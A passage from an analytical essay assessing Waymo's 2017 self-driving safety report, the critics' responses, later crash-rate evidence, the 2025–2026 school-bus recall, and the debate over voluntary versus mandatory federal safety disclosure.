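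Waymo wrote that 94% of crashes "involve" human error, a more careful claim than Kalra and Paddock's statement, citing NHTSA, that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes. The study does not show that a car without a human driver would avoid 94% of crashes, though readers could easily conclude this from Waymo's sentence. Among the critical reasons assigned to drivers, 41% were recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33% were decision errors, such as misjudging a gap. Software also has to recognize hazards and judge gaps, and Waymo's disengagements for perception and prediction problems show that its software sometimes made mistakes in these tasks.

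Waymo's argument would have been stronger if it had focused on mistakes a computer cannot make. An automated car does not drink or fall asleep, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes.

### Driverless cars in Arizona and a permit application in California

Waymo soon acted on its own judgment of readiness. On 7 November 2017, less than four weeks after the report came out, John Krafcik announced at a conference in Lisbon that some of the minivans were driving in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo Is Already Running Self-Driving Cars With No One Behind the Wheel* (Hughes, 2017) reported that the cars had been doing this since mid-October.

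A Waymo employee still rode in each car, but not in the front seat, and the cars stayed within a 100-square-mile area of Chandler, as The National reported. Hughes gave the limit as a 100-mile radius, which can't be right, because that would cover about 31,000 square miles, and Fortune (2017) reported that the area would eventually grow to about 600 square miles.

In the announcement, Waymo (2017) justified the step with the same kinds of figures as in the report: 3.5 million road miles, more than 20,000 scenario tests and, by then, over 10 million simulated miles a day. It also cited the backup systems and referred readers to the safety report for details of its preparations. The report did not specify which tests the cars had to pass before Waymo removed the driver, or who at the company made the decision.

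In April 2018, Waymo applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for a permit to test 52 minivans without drivers. The application, Waymo's *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), has the safety report attached, and Waymo wrote that the other documents "supplement" it. California required applicants to submit a copy of any safety assessment they had already made public, so Waymo had to include the report, even though the federal government had not required it to produce one.

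Waymo was more specific in the application than in the October report. It included a boundary map, set a maximum posted speed limit of 65 mph, and ruled out snow, ice, heavy rain and flooded roads for the first driverless tests. It also said explicitly that it had considered the 12 elements of ADS 2.0 during product development. Its road mileage had reached 5 million. At the human rate, 0.06 deaths would be expected over that distance, up from 0.04 for the earlier mileage.

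The state required Waymo itself to certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions as close as practicable to each operational design domain, and that it had reasonably determined they were safe to operate there. The form has no pass mark. Of the ten attachments, only the safety report is devoted to how Waymo designed and tested the cars, and it has no test results.

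## What critics said and what later evidence showed

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit advocacy group, criticized Waymo's driverless plans on the day Krafcik announced them. In *Google Must Release Robot Car Safety Record*, he demanded that Waymo publish its Arizona driving records before carrying passengers there without a test driver. He cited Waymo's disengagements in California as proof that the cars weren't ready. This was too harsh, because disengagement counts show little about safety, but Arizona had no public records of this kind, so Simpson had little other evidence to use.

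### Marketing or evidence

In January 2018, Simpson said the report "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment and analysis", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, but he gave Waymo credit for having "done something" when no other company had. By September, Ford and General Motors had also published assessments, and he was more critical. *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018) quotes him as calling all three "slick marketing brochures" that did not show which tests the cars had passed.

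Friendlier reviewers also thought the report was marketing. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Drops Comprehensive Self-Driving Safety Assessment, Tries to Educate Public* ranked it among the best attempts by any company to educate the public, but warned readers that it was still an advertisement. HackerNoon called it "clearly a marketing document" and found its account of the technology "far beyond non-technical readers, and far too simple for technical ones". The Truth About Cars agreed that experts would want more, but thought ordinary readers could follow it.

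The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is the first company to give a detailed self-driving safety report* (2017) described the report as the most detailed account yet of how any company equips and trains self-driving vehicles. The report also confirmed that Waymo planned to run a ride service, which the press had expected for some time.

Waymo argued that self-driving cars could make roads safer only if people trusted them, so the company had to explain them. The government had also asked for a concise document that would build public trust, so a readable overview was a reasonable response. But neither point answers Simpson's main criticism, because a company that publishes to win trust has little reason to include results that might weaken it.

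Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, wrote in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) that any company with a safety report was in the top 10% for transparency, because about 90% had not released one. He praised Uber for giving more detail than usual, but wanted to judge its report on its merits, not by whether Uber was ahead of its competitors. The same reasoning applies to Waymo, which was ahead of its competitors in October 2017 simply because it published first.

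### What Waymo added in 2020 and 2023

In October 2020, Waymo met part of Simpson's demand by releasing the kind of crash counts its 2017 report had left out. The data covered 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix in 2019 and 2020, including 65,000 miles without a safety driver, according to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. In another 29 cases a test driver took over, and Waymo predicted from simulations that the car would otherwise have had a collision.

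Without test drivers, the software would have had about 47 contacts, 2.6 times the actual number. Waymo's head of field safety said other road users had made errors or broken rules in all 47. But in 29 of those cases, the test drivers had faced the same bad driving and avoided a collision, so Waymo could still improve the software by studying what they did.

Waymo cautioned against comparing these figures with ordinary accident rates. It had counted minor bumps that people rarely report, and all the miles were on selected suburban roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less.

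A companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and Smith, 2020), explains how the company decides that its cars are ready. It divides the work into hardware, driving behavior and operations. Waymo evaluates driving behavior on the ability to avoid crashes, complete trips without a driver, and follow the rules of the road. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams resolves safety issues, including those that come up in deployment decisions. The 2017 report did not identify any such body.

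For each new deployment, Waymo reviews the results of all its methods together and gives approval if it finds no "unreasonable risks to safety". In the paper, Waymo says this decision relies on "careful safety and engineering judgment", so outsiders can't reproduce it even though they can follow the process.

In 2023 Waymo published a white paper on how it builds a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a third-party summary, describes the paper as a shift from descriptive reporting to formal argument and says it introduced a "Case Credibility Assessment". The paper was closer than the 2017 report to what Simpson had asked for, because a safety case has to include the results of validation tests, although a method for building one does not supply those results.

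### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

The strongest evidence came from driverless service. Waymo maintains an online safety hub that compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, driven without a human driver, through June 2026. The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo takes the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, sorts them by severity and divides by its rider-only miles.
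2. It works out a human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.
3. It weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them.

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were down 95%, with about 3 instead of 58.

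Three is a small count, with a 95% Poisson interval (the standard range of uncertainty for rare events) of 0.6 to 8.8. Even so, that range would put the reduction between 85% and 99%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Waymo's 2017 report had concentrated on four common types of crash. The hub uses slightly different categories, but they are close enough for a rough check of how the cars have done on each:

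| Crash type in 2017 | Nearest category in the hub | Injury crashes at the human rate | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Turning or crossing at an intersection | Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Running off the road | Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Changing lanes | Lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |

The cars improved least on rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of their injury crashes. A car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind, though braking less abruptly may help. The hub's categories do not separate crashes in which the Waymo was hit from those in which it hit someone else.

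The human crash rate excludes freeways, and the cities in the comparison get little snow. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures show that the cars do better than the average driver, but not that they do better than a sober and attentive one. Waymo says the hub doesn't establish that the cars are "safe enough", a question it leaves to its safety case.

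Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge. The fleet has now driven more than the roughly 250 million miles after which a record with no deaths would be meaningful, but the hub combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate rate for deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as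 Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did 4% worse than people, though the sample there was small. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because the researchers needed mileage figures that Waymo provided voluntarily, and Waymo's hub quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "research partners". But the institute chose its own standard for which crashes to count, so its agreement with Waymo on injuries is good evidence that the benefit is real.

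### The school-bus recall

In 2017, Waymo added 19 driving skills to the government's list, including responding to school buses. In 2025, its cars were illegally passing school buses, which is dangerous even when it doesn't cause a crash.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with flashing red lights. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had already updated the software before it filed the recall. It considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal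 school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

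The car's first response was correct, and better than the five other drivers' responses. The remote worker Waymo relied on when the software's confidence was low made the mistake. Testing the software alone would not have caught this failure, so a company has to test its remote staff as part of the driving system.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

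Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That may reflect a real improvement, but police do not ticket every violation, and schools were out for the summer during part of that time.

None of this contradicts the crash data, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. But it does support Simpson's complaint about the 2017 report, which listed the skill but gave readers no way to tell how well the cars performed it.

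### Whether voluntary disclosure works

Simpson also complained about the government's voluntary program. By his count in September 2018, 55 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California, and three had published a federal self-assessment. "If the voluntary la-di-da program was working, you'd have 55," he told Laing. Honda had no plans to publish one soon, Hyundai was not releasing anything at that point, and Toyota was still exploring the idea.

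Heidi King, NHTSA's deputy administrator, defended the voluntary approach in a speech that summer. She argued that it suited a technology at this stage "because a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". But NHTSA would need information from companies to know whether regulation was necessary, and most had not published any.

The three published assessments were useful for comparing business plans. Traffic Technology Today used them to report that all three companies were testing Level 4 cars for ride services in geofenced areas, that only Waymo had converted an existing model, and that GM wanted to build cars with no human controls. It also noted that GM promised to reduce congestion without explaining how. It did not say which company's cars were safest.

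In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber published its safety report that November. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend rules but not impose them, urged NHTSA to require safety assessments and set up a process for evaluating them, but NHTSA did neither.

More companies published assessments over time. In August 2026, NHTSA's index had 26 companies, and the agency listed nine others, including Uber and Lyft, whose links no longer worked. Tesla was on neither list. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gives a better measure of uptake. Of the 59 companies the agency counted in the field, 27 (46%) had published an assessment in seven years. NHTSA estimated the work at about 600 hours and $70,600 per assessment, which is little for a company that builds self-driving cars, so cost probably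 doesn't explain why so many didn't publish one.

NHTSA's records of the scheme are also unreliable. The agency wrote that it knew of no company that had updated its full assessment, although Waymo had done so in September 2020. Its table of publication dates has no entry for 2017, when Waymo's first report came out, and only one for 2018, when both Ford and GM published theirs.

NHTSA issued that notice because its permission to collect the assessments was about to expire. The insurance institute responded by asking that companies explain where they would publish crash and mileage data. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety board, repeated the call for mandatory assessments and wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA replied that changes to the guidance were outside the scope of a renewal. It kept the contents the same, lowered its forecast from 20 new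 assessments a year to four, and now has approval to collect them until 30 April 2028.

### Compulsory reports and pending rules

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Waymo and the insurance institute both used these reports in their studies, so the best evidence about Waymo's safety comes partly from federally required reports.

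However, the mandate does not cover mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but the institute found that other companies do not. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either without their mileage. Voluntary disclosure therefore made it possible to assess Waymo, which had good results to show, but not Cruise or Zoox.

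Recalls also produce specific information, but only after something has gone wrong. In another 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that on higher-speed roads, Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix.

Congress considered stricter rules in 2017, but neither of that year's bills on compulsory assessments became law. Their successor, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

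A safety case is more demanding than a self-assessment, but it is useful only if someone reads it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. Brooks (2026) also told the subcommittee in his testimony that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

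The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, and an industry group representing Waymo supports it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Overriding state laws could leave the public worse off, since California's rules produced the disengagement reports that critics relied on in 2017 and gave the state the power to ban the cars from its freeways in 2026.

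A separate transportation bill, which includes the first federal framework for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles, has moved further. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May. Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned in June that agreement on automated vehicles more broadly was still uncertain.

NHTSA may act before Congress. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency planned to define behavioral competencies for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. He wanted standards objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. The plan followed the failures around school buses and construction zones. Such tests would set a pass mark for skills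 like those in Waymo's 2017 appendix.
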